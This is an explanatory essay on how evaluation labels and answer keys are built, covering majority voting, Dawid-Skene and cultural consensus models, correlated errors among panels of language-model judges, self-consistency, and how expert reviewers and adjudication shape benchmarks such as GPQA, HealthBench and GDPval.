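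The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a general version of this problem as a tension between competence and independence. Votes can be correlated even when voters don't talk to each other, because they share evidence, concepts and working conditions. Five labellers in separate rooms may all read the same vague instruction and check the same misleading website. One can restore independence formally by considering only questions where these shared influences are the same. But in some of those groups of questions the influences are misleading, and voters are wrong more often than right. A weaker version of the theorem still holds. If the shared influences help voters more often than they mislead them, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the share of questions on which the influences help.

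Condorcet's assumption of equal ability matters too. If one labeller is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The developer would get more accurate labels by using only the first labeller, but would need to know which of the three is the most accurate.

According to the encyclopedia, the condition that one option is right requires only that whatever makes it right doesn't depend on the vote. A social convention that existed before the vote would qualify. If the vote makes an answer correct, the majority is always right by definition, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer 25 labellers to five.

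### Estimating each labeller's error rates without an answer key

A developer with an answer key could measure each labeller's accuracy and give the better ones more weight, but the labellers are there to produce the key. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) found a way to estimate the correct answers and each labeller's accuracy together. They were working on a medical problem in which several doctors had taken the same patient's history and their records differed.

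The model includes how common each true label is and, for each labeller, a table of the probabilities of choosing each label when the true one is "correct" and when it is "incorrect". It assumes that the labellers' choices are independent once the true label is fixed. The algorithm alternates between estimating the tables from the estimated true labels and re-estimating the true labels from the tables.

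Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each judge the same 100 outputs. The majority calls 60 correct and 40 incorrect. Ana votes against the majority on 3 of the 60 and 2 of the 40, Ben on 12 and 8, and Chloe on 15 and 10.

The algorithm can start by treating the majority labels as true and counting errors. By that count Ana is 95% accurate, Ben 80% and Chloe 75%, on both kinds of output. It then returns to each output and calculates how likely it is to be correct, given who voted which way. On three outputs, Ben and Chloe said "correct" and Ana said "incorrect". For each possible true label, the algorithm multiplies how common the label is by the probability of those three votes:

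$$\text{correct: } 0.6 \times 0.05 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.018$$
$$\text{incorrect: } 0.4 \times 0.95 \times 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.019$$

The probability that such an output is correct is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.019), or 49%, so Ana has narrowly outvoted the other two. In the second round, the algorithm counts errors again, this time counting each of these outputs as 49% correct and 51% incorrect. Ben's and Chloe's estimated accuracies drop by a few percentage points, Ana's rises slightly, and the probability that the three outputs are correct falls below 40%. The rounds continue until the estimates stop changing, a procedure Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure".

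Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that a labeller who says "correct" 90% of the time regardless of the output has no effect on the model's result, because that labeller is equally likely to say it whether or not the output is correct. A labeller with a strong bias can still be informative, since the model corrects for the bias. The model also gives a probability for every label, which agreement statistics such as kappa can't do. Passonneau and Carpenter tested the method on the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. The crowd labels cost less than half as much as conventional ones from trained annotators, and for most sentences the model gave one answer a high probability.

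That confidence rests entirely on agreement. Suppose Ben and Chloe share a misconception that Ana doesn't. They will agree with each other, Ana will look unreliable, and her votes will count for a little less each round. Nothing in the votes could correct this, because the model would fit them exactly as well if you swapped "correct" and "incorrect" among the true labels and exchanged the rows of each labeller's table to match. Starting from the majority labels amounts to assuming that most labellers are mostly right. Passonneau and Carpenter similarly write that with too many labellers who deliberately give wrong answers, the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". Honest mistakes can have the same effect, so a developer who suspects a shared error needs evidence from outside the panel, such as some items with known answers.

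### When the consensus is what you want to measure

Anthropologists use a closely related model for a different purpose. An ethnographer who asks villagers which plants are good for a fever knows neither the right answers nor which villagers know the most. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from the interviews. They called a person's knowledge of the shared answers "cultural competence", and their approach became known as cultural consensus theory.

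In the simplest version of the model, a person either knows an answer or guesses. Two people who both know it will agree, and otherwise they agree only by luck. Once you correct for lucky matches, the agreement between two people should equal one person's competence multiplied by the other's. Three people are then enough to solve for all the competences. If the corrected agreement is 0.72 between the first and second, 0.63 between the first and third, and 0.56 between the second and third, the first person's competence is $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.63 / 0.56}$, or 0.9. The second and third people's competences are 0.8 and 0.7. The model then weights each person's answers by competence. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* compares this to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

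A mistaken belief that everybody in the village shares is no problem here, even though the mathematics is very close to Dawid and Skene's, because the ethnographer wants to know what the village believes. If all the villagers recommend a useless plant for fever, then "this plant is good for a fever" is the correct answer to the ethnographer's question. A chemist testing the plant would be answering a different question. Individual villagers can still be mistaken, since they may not know what the rest of the village thinks.

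This model makes the constitutive reading usable, and it suits some of the questions developers ask labellers. Whether a message would strike people in Manila as rude, or whether a phrase is a normal way to end a business letter, depends on what a community shares. For those questions, a well-run poll of the right community is about as good a standard as there can be. The model also requires a single shared set of answers, which researchers test for by checking whether one pattern accounts for most of the agreement between people. If the labellers fall into two camps, the weighted answers don't describe either camp properly.

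Software can process labels for "is this reply rude?" and "is this dose safe?" in the same way and return equally tidy probabilities, so a developer can't tell from the calculation which kind of question the labellers answered. A high probability may be all the developer needs for the question about rudeness, but for the question about the dose it could reflect a mistake that many labellers made.

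### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

Between fully independent judges and judges who always err together there is a continuum, and a formula from survey statistics measures where a panel falls on it. Take each judge's errors as a row of ones and zeros (1 for wrong, 0 for right) and calculate the average correlation $r$ between pairs of rows. The effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

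The effective number of independent votes, $m$, comes from comparing the variances of two averages. The average of $m$ independent votes has variance $\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one vote. If each pair of votes has correlation $r$, the average of $n$ votes has variance $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)r)/n$. Setting the two equal gives $m = n/(1+(n-1)r)$. If $r$ is 0, nine judges are worth nine independent votes, and if $r$ is 1 they are worth one. Even a small correlation reduces $m$ considerably. At $r = 0.1$, nine judges are worth five independent votes, and no number of judges can be worth more than $1/r$, which is ten.

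The effective number measures how stable the average is, so it doesn't translate directly into accuracy. Calculating it also requires a set of items with trusted answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which votes were errors.

### Nine models and about two votes

Developers increasingly replace human labellers with panels of language models, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do on ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 human labels per item, using the majority human label as the right answer. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama 4. On 1,000 of the MNLI items, which have three possible labels, the individual models were wrong 28% to 36% of the time.

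The average correlation between the nine judges' errors was 0.391, which makes their votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent at the same rates, the expected counts would be about 29 and 0.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would have been if each model had kept its own pattern of errors but voted independently. The simulation accounted for differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed. It predicted about 94% accuracy, but the real panel of nine models scored 72.0%, practically the same as the best single model (71.8%). Condorcet's two-option formula would give about 87% for nine judges as accurate as these models. With three labels, independent wrong votes often split, which helps the right answer win.

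| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Prediction for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

AlphaNLI is the part of ChaosNLI about choosing between two explanations. In RewardBench, a judge picks the better of two chatbot replies.

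The nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Accuracy on the other items was only 63.1%, so a developer could reasonably use unanimity to decide which items a person should check first, but should expect about one unanimous answer in eleven to be wrong on items like these.

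Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. The first five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, so the last four together added about a fifth of a vote. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made the results slightly worse, with 1.94 effective votes and 69.2% accuracy.

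More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't reliably improve the panel's accuracy either. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the plain majority, as one would expect when the judges who agree most also make the same mistakes. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. Kohli also weighted the models by their measured accuracy, which requires an answer key, and gained 0.2 percentage points on MNLI. Weights designed to cancel the correlations raised accuracy to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it on AlphaNLI.

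The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Kohli puts human panels at 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, around twice the figures for the models. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the pooled crowd and treating them as the votes of ten interchangeable people. An actual team of ten, recruited through one agency and trained on the same examples, might well share more errors. The reference answer also favours people, because it is the majority view of the same crowd. When most of the crowd makes a mistake, that mistake is scored as correct, and every model that avoids it is marked wrong.

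Treating the majority label as correct affects the main result too. Of the 51 items that all nine models got "wrong", 36 came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, and on 22 fewer than half the annotators chose the winning label. On some of these items, the models probably gave a defensible answer that narrowly lost the vote. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent votes, and RewardBench, which has its own answer key, gave the lowest figure of the four datasets. So the panel does seem to lack independence, even if the gap of 22 percentage points on MNLI overstates how often it was mistaken.

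*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with newer models and an expert answer key. It tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions checked by legal specialists. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which one.

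Manrique and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that majority voting "does not help". The 15 models averaged about 75%, so the majority beat a typical member by nine or ten percentage points. On MNLI, Kohli's panel beat its average member by about four points. The best model is a better choice than the panel only if the developer knows which model it is, and finding out requires an answer key. For a developer without one, a panel is a sensible precaution against picking a bad judge, but it is much less useful as proof that an answer is right.

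### Models that disagree can still share errors

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They compared models' answers on two large multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Any two models that scored above 60% gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions on MMLU-Pro and 17–32% on GPQA. They conclude that models with similar scores can make quite different errors.

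This is consistent with Kohli's result, because two models can differ on a quarter of all questions and still make the same mistakes far more often than chance would produce. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, one would be right and the other wrong on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of the questions. They would differ on at least that many, because they might also choose different wrong answers. Yang and Wang's range lies below 42%, and independent errors could produce a figure as low as 16% only if both models were right about 91% of the time. A correlation of $r$ between the models' errors multiplies the 42% by $1 - r$. At Kohli's average of 0.391, that gives about 26%, which is within Yang and Wang's range.

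*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore make a panel more accurate without making its judges' errors more independent.

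Yang and Wang also show that models can disagree with each other and still share an error. They had eight models rescore pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme in American schools, which human graders had already scored. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 using the human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 using the models' scores, depending on the model. If the human graders were right, averaging the eight models would smooth out their differences but still give an answer that was too low.

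Their simulation of a drug trial shows more clearly how systematic error can distort results. One simulated annotator mislabels 15% of patients' records at random. Another is nearly 94% accurate but tends to miss side effects in patients who took the new drug. The true effect is 1.0. The first annotator's labels give an estimate of 0.62, and the more accurate annotator's labels give 0.37, which makes the drug look safer than it is.

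### When one model keeps giving the same answer

A cheaper alternative to a panel of labellers is to ask one model the same question many times. Researchers use "self-consistency" to mean the share of the model's answers that match the most common one. Using the most common answer often improves accuracy. Some developers also treat high self-consistency as a sign that the answer is right, or reward it in training.

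Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested self-consistency as a measure of confidence, using results from 53 participants in a graduate computing course, who drew 50 answers to each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% overall, so consistency was almost useless as a sign of accuracy.

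Self-consistency was a better guide to accuracy for a smaller model. GPT-4.1 mini, when told to reason step by step, was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when it was consistent. Across all the models and tests, self-consistency was modestly related to accuracy. Part of the consistency depended on the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions.

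These models are old, and Ding didn't test models trained specifically to reason. In a smaller check on Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was highly consistent on 88% of the questions and wrong on 36% of those. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that error rate was 20%. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models gave wrong answers, according to the key, on six of the 46 questions that could be compared. The key may be wrong on at least one of these, since all four models chose the same other option.

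Repeated samples from one model are weak evidence because they add few effective votes. Fifty samples share the same training and the same gaps in knowledge, so a model that has learned something false will mostly repeat it. More samples give a better estimate of what the model tends to say. Other models add some independent information, but in Kohli's tests nine of them counted for little more than two votes. The GPQA questions were much harder than the MNLI ones, so the results don't show that unanimous models are generally right nine times in ten and self-consistency only half the time.

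### Two criteria, three graders and two possible verdicts

Majority voting has another difficulty that would remain even with honest, competent and fully independent judges. Developers often have judges fill in a rubric, a list of criteria that they mark as met or not met. Suppose a reply about a medicine passes only if it gives the right dose and also covers the main risks, and three graders fill in the form:

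| | Right dose? | Covers the main risks? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | yes | yes | pass |
| Grader 2 | yes | no | fail |
| Grader 3 | no | yes | fail |
| Majority | yes | yes | fail |

Two of the three graders say the dose is right and two say the reply covers the risks, but only one says both. If the developer takes a majority on each criterion and then applies the rule that a reply must meet both, the reply passes. If each grader applies the rule and the developer takes a majority of their verdicts, it fails. The results differ even though each grader is consistent, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. The contradictory labels for insults and harassment had the same structure.

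The two methods also lead to different mistakes. Suppose each grader has an 80% chance of judging each criterion correctly, independently of all other judgements. A reply that meets both criteria will pass about 80% of the time if the developer votes criterion by criterion, but only about 70% of the time if the developer votes on the verdicts, because a grader has to judge both criteria correctly to vote for a pass. For a reply that meets just one criterion, voting on the verdicts is slightly more accurate, correctly failing it 93% of the time instead of 91%.

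Voting on each criterion is usually better for a benchmark, since it wrongly fails fewer good replies and gives a reason for the result. A developer screening for dangerous medical advice may prefer a vote on the labellers' verdicts and accept more false alarms. But in the example above, that developer would have to tell the model's makers that the reply failed even though the majority found nothing wrong with the dose and nothing missing from the risks. The developer should choose the method before the votes come in, because the same three forms can support either result.

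## Using expert reviewers

If most people believe something false about a medicine, hiring more labellers won't correct the answer key. Developers usually hire subject experts instead, and then have to decide who qualifies, what material and how much time the experts get, whether they see the proposed answer before giving their own, how many judge each item, and what to do when they disagree.

### Who counts as an expert

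Expertise can be narrower than a job title suggests. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 experts with degrees and teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. One video, about the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of division, although cells copy their DNA before division starts. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The researchers' AI judge detected the error. The experts were well qualified to rate a video's pacing or examples, but checking the facts required a biologist.

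OpenAI recruited experts by occupation for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as accountancy and nursing. Candidates needed at least four years of experience in their occupation, and the average expert had 14. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants got to contribute tasks.

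Experience is easy to verify, but it doesn't show that someone judges well. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test at Forum AI, which assembles expert panels to evaluate AI systems. Candidates work through practice cases, some deliberately ambiguous, and Forum AI looks at how carefully they reason, not whether they reach the expected answer. It also prefers people whose conclusions others routinely challenge, such as analysts and investigators. This seems better than counting years of experience, but recruiters may pick people who reason as they do and then take the panel's agreement as a sign that it is right.

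### What the experts see, and for how long

In medical imaging, expert reviewers often judge the same images as the AI. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 167 sets of eye images that researchers had used to test diagnostic software. The answers counted as correct typically came from experienced graders who looked at those images. If a disease doesn't show in a photograph, the graders and the software will both miss it, and the software's wrong answer will count as correct. A few studies used better evidence, such as an examination with dilated pupils.

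Experts also need time to check a long document or a spreadsheet. The graders in GDPval saw a request, its reference files and two or more pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, and ranked the work without knowing who had produced it. A comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, three graders judged each of a model's three attempts at 220 tasks. That makes 1,980 comparisons, or at least 2,000 hours of professional time, for one model. The time required probably explains why *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a later study that reused the tasks, had AI models do the grading.

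To hide the source of the work, Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged, and they warn that graders may have recognised some models. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### Answer first, then read the explanation

GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is the best-known test in which experts answered the questions before seeing the key. Each question's writer supplied an answer and an explanation. Other experts in the field answered the question, then read the explanation and said whether they themselves had made a mistake. A question counted as objective if an expert either reached the writer's answer independently or recognised afterwards that it was right.

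The experts chose the question author's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields, who had free use of the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average, scored 34%, where guessing would give 25%. So on about a quarter of the questions, an expert chose a different answer and didn't clearly identify a mistake of their own. The answer key may be wrong for some of these questions, and for others the expert may not have known enough.

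The nine percentage points between 65% and 74% rest on weaker evidence than the rest. Suppose an author's answer has an 80% chance of being right before anyone checks it. An expert who is right 65% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, will choose the author's answer 65% of the time if it is right and about 12% of the time if it is wrong. Agreement is therefore 5.6 times as likely when the author is right, and it raises the 80% to about 96%. (If the author and the expert learned the same mistake from the same textbook, it raises it by much less.)

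People who have already seen an answer are less likely to notice that it is wrong, and EduPanel gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. After the experts had rated the videos alone, Dong and colleagues showed them the AI judge's scores and reasons, with some scores changed to be wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that errors had been planted. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. Even when a planted score was four points off, they caught it only 55% of the time.

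Experts therefore stayed silent on 90% of correct scores and 56% of planted errors, so silence was only 1.6 times as likely for a correct score. If the chance of a correct answer is again 80% beforehand, silence raises it to about 87%. Rating videos isn't much like answering physics questions, so the comparison with GPQA is rough, but it suggests that a developer should take a reviewer's objection more seriously than a reviewer's approval, since objections were 4.4 times as likely for a planted error as for a correct score.

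The experts also agreed with one another more after seeing the AI's comments, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.38 to 0.50. All 12 had read the same comments, which would tend to make them agree more whether or not the comments were right, but Dong and colleagues treat the increase as evidence that the AI helped. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but the researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. Against references based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points.

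Reading an explanation is still useful because it can help reviewers catch their own mistakes. A chemist who has dropped a minus sign may notice it when reading the author's working, and that slip should not count as a real disagreement. A developer can record each reviewer's answers before and after reading the explanation and report them separately, as Rein and colleagues did.

Experts can test a finished answer key the same way. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions about how a fictional character would respond to a situation. Three experts who had not worked on the questions answered 176 of them without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 (89.2%), and two chose it on the other 19. A key that other experts can reproduce is about as good as a key can be for questions about fictional characters.

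*PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with patient records, took the opposite approach. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed 100 drafted tasks against a checklist and approved each one after revision. This is a good way to find unrealistic or unsafe tasks, but EduPanel's experts missed more than half the errors when they also reviewed existing material.

### Physicians as the standard in HealthBench

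The eye-image review also found that 17% of the datasets had one grader, 26% had two and 25% had three or more. The remaining studies didn't specify. When there is only one grader, their mistakes become part of the answer key. Adding a second exposes many of those mistakes but doesn't show who is right, and adding a third makes a majority possible.

OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark that scores AI replies in health conversations, in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and one might require a reply to mention a danger sign. A smaller part of HealthBench uses 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. OpenAI labels this part "Validated by 2+ physicians".

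Two physicians can agree that a criterion matters and still disagree about whether a reply meets it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on the consensus criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and since 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, most of these disagreements were ties. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was roughly 0.37, close to the figure for EduPanel's experts before they saw the AI.

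One might expect physicians to disagree most where medicine itself is uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas found otherwise. Other physicians had already tagged some conversations according to the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

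A physician who doesn't know the best treatment can still tell whether a reply admits that nobody knows. If the conversation omits the patient's age, though, two physicians may imagine different patients. Developers can prevent this by writing fuller conversations, but most of the disagreement would probably remain, because the tags explain only about 3% of its variation.

Borgohain and Mariathas overstate case-specific noise when they attribute 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to it. Their statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the reply, so the 81.8% includes real differences between good and bad replies. These differences make up about a quarter of it, by a rough calculation from their figures.

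Requiring agreement on the criteria also made the test easier. Seven OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, scored between 32.0% and 67.2% on the full HealthBench and between 88.7% and 96.5% on the consensus part. The criteria that several physicians endorse for many conversations are probably the basic ones, and most of these models already met them.

A newer version, *HealthBench Professional*, uses conversations that physicians had with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each conversation over three phases. About 190 physicians took part, and OpenAI chose 525 conversations from 15,079 candidates, favouring those that were difficult for its models. The extra reviewers should catch more omissions and badly worded criteria. But if the physicians revise one another's drafts, they are again reacting to an existing answer, so their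 opinions aren't independent.

### Professional preferences in GDPval

GDPval had no answer key. Graders judged whether the model's work was better than the human professional's (scored 1), equally good (0.5) or worse (0). Patwardhan and colleagues defined agreement between two graders as 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores. Average agreement was 70.8%.

That agreement rate is lower than it sounds, because a grader who called every comparison a tie would get at least 50% agreement with any other grader. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, partly because graders agree more often by chance when a model usually loses. GPT-4o, for example, won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who voted for it at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time.

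Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts in the same occupation to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. These experts judged the model's work better in about 23% of the new ratings and bad or worse in around 29%, including roughly 3% "catastrophic". Their most common verdict was that it was usable but weaker than the professional's. Nobody reviewed GPT-5's wins again, and some of those would presumably have become losses, so the 23% doesn't mean that its overall score was too low.

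With nearly 2,000 comparisons per model, disagreements of this kind largely average out, but a taste that the graders share does not. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first, and Patwardhan and colleagues say it excelled in particular on document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. A well-designed slide deck with a wrong total could beat a plain one with the right total. A developer who wants to know whether work is correct should ask the experts about correctness separately from asking which version they prefer.

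### Vote, discussion or a senior reviewer

When experts disagree, the developer can count votes or use adjudication, in which the experts discuss the case or another reviewer decides it. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting with discussion. Three retina specialists separately graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye from diabetes, on a five-step scale. They then discussed every image they had graded differently until they agreed.

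On 1,813 images, the discussion changed 113 of the grades that a majority vote would have given, 97 of them to a more severe grade. After discussion, the specialists graded 210 images as showing moderate or worse disease. The majority vote had missed 25 of these (11.9%), including 22 graded as showing no disease. Each specialist alone had missed between 18% and 26%.

Discussion helped because the signs are tiny, and one person may spot something that two others overlook and would outvote. Krause and colleagues also compared the specialists' final grades with a vote by three general ophthalmologists, and a specialist looked for the cause of each difference. In 36% of these cases, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a minute bulge in a blood vessel. Marks such as dust on the lens caused another 20%. The specialists also found that the official boundaries between grades were unclear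 in places, and agreeing on more precise definitions resolved many of their disagreements.

The choice of standard affected how much progress the researchers could see in their own software. They measured it by AUC, the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen image with moderate or worse disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it:

| Version of the software | AUC, majority vote | AUC, after discussion |
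|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original, sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

By the majority standard the original looked better than it was, so the improvement looked smaller.

This is good evidence in favour of discussion, with two reservations. Krause and colleagues had no independent test of the patients' eyes, so "missed" means that the same three specialists later changed their minds. The specialists also discussed only images on which they had differed, so if all three had overlooked the same bulge, nobody rechecked the image.

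Other eye studies settled disagreements with less work, but their methods had drawbacks. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* had three consultants vote and discarded any eye on which all three differed. This probably removed some of the hardest cases, on which the software might also have failed. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, some images never reached a specialist. When the software and the human grader agreed on one of these images, the study treated their shared grade as correct, so any mistake they shared counted as a success for both. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study of screening in Liberia, had two optometrists grade separately and a senior eye specialist decide when they differed. This method is fast and always produces an answer,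 but the standard for disputed images is one person's opinion.

### When a senior fact-checker decides

How much that matters depends on how often the first reviewers disagree. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) had experts assess AI answers to political questions. Two or more experts judged each item, and a senior expert settled their differences. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 for what type of source an answer cited, 0.72 for whether the answer was politically neutral, and only 0.39 for whether a factual claim was true.

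The experts agreed more about neutrality, which they judged with a flowchart and detailed rules, than about facts. The 0.72 shows that they applied the rules in the same way, though Wilde and colleagues accept that reasonable people could dispute the rules themselves. For factual claims, most disagreements were about how strictly to read the wording. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could agree on which governments say this and still differ about whether they amount to most.

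About 20% of the claims in the test were false by design. If the experts called claims false at about that rate, an alpha of 0.39 means they disagreed on roughly one claim in five. For those claims, the answer in the key depends on how strictly the senior fact-checker reads a sentence.

To study the experts' mistakes, Wilde and colleagues then had a senior fact-checker review over 200 claims that experts had marked as true and an AI judge had marked as false. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim had a real ambiguity or technical flaw. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some were still in force.

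The 60% is not the experts' error rate. It was measured only on claims where the AI had objected. The experts were also told to mark a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it, and to pass ambiguous ones, so on some of the 60% they were following instructions. Even so, a developer who treated the experts' labels as final would have counted the AI as wrong on every one of these claims.

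### Keeping the doctors' uncertainty

Voting, discussion and review by a senior doctor all produce one label per case, even if the doctors were unsure. A dermatologist looking at a photograph of a rash will often write a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions it could be. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* that the usual evaluation ignores both the uncertainty in each doctor's list and the disagreement between doctors.

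Suppose two dermatologists rank eczema first and psoriasis second, and a third ranks them the other way round. A majority vote makes eczema the correct answer, and a model that says eczema gets full marks. We could instead give a condition one point for each first place and half a point for each second. Eczema then has 2.5 of the 4.5 points, or 56%, and psoriasis has 44%. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), a companion paper, calls these numbers plausibilities, meaning how plausible it is that each condition is the true one. If the plausibilities are accurate, a model that says eczema in cases like this will be right 56% of the time on average.

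There is no single correct way to turn reviewers' lists into plausibilities, so Stutz and colleagues draw many possible sets of plausibilities, calculate the model's accuracy for each, and average the results. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the accuracy is. When they applied this to skin conditions, a large share of the cases were seriously uncertain. The standard method overestimated performance, and measured performance could change by several percentage points, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

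The method can't correct a mistake that all the dermatologists make, because the plausibilities come from their lists. A biopsy would be better evidence, but it doesn't always settle the diagnosis either. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases in three Spanish hospitals, in which specialists who examined the tissue itself agreed with an average kappa of only about 0.5. So a model that matches expert labels 94% of the time doesn't necessarily match the patients' actual conditions 94% of the time, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out.

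### When experts are a better standard

The research that Goldfarb and colleagues cite gives expert judgement only qualified support, though they call it irreplaceable. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Philip Tetlock found that experts do poorly at long-range political prediction, where both are scarce. Work going back to Paul Meehl in 1954 found that simple mechanical rules often beat clinicians' unstructured judgement. Goldfarb and colleagues reasonably take this last result as a reason to turn experts' reasoning into explicit rules, but it is also a reason to doubt experts who haven't done so.

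Whether medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis and legal reasoning meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions depends on the task. A surgeon usually learns within days whether an operation went well. A pharmacist who tells a customer that ibuprofen is safe may never hear what happened to the customer's kidneys, and a physician who grades chatbot replies learns nothing about the patients. In one study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked twice at the same borderline breast biopsy gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. A developer can ask what feedback the experts have had on this kind of judgement, and can give them some items twice to check their consistency.

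Feedback doesn't help if the whole field has the same mistaken belief. Until the 1980s, most doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium was the main cause. A panel of leading specialists in 1980 would have marked that answer wrong with very high agreement, and a vote, a discussion or a senior reviewer would not have corrected the mistake.

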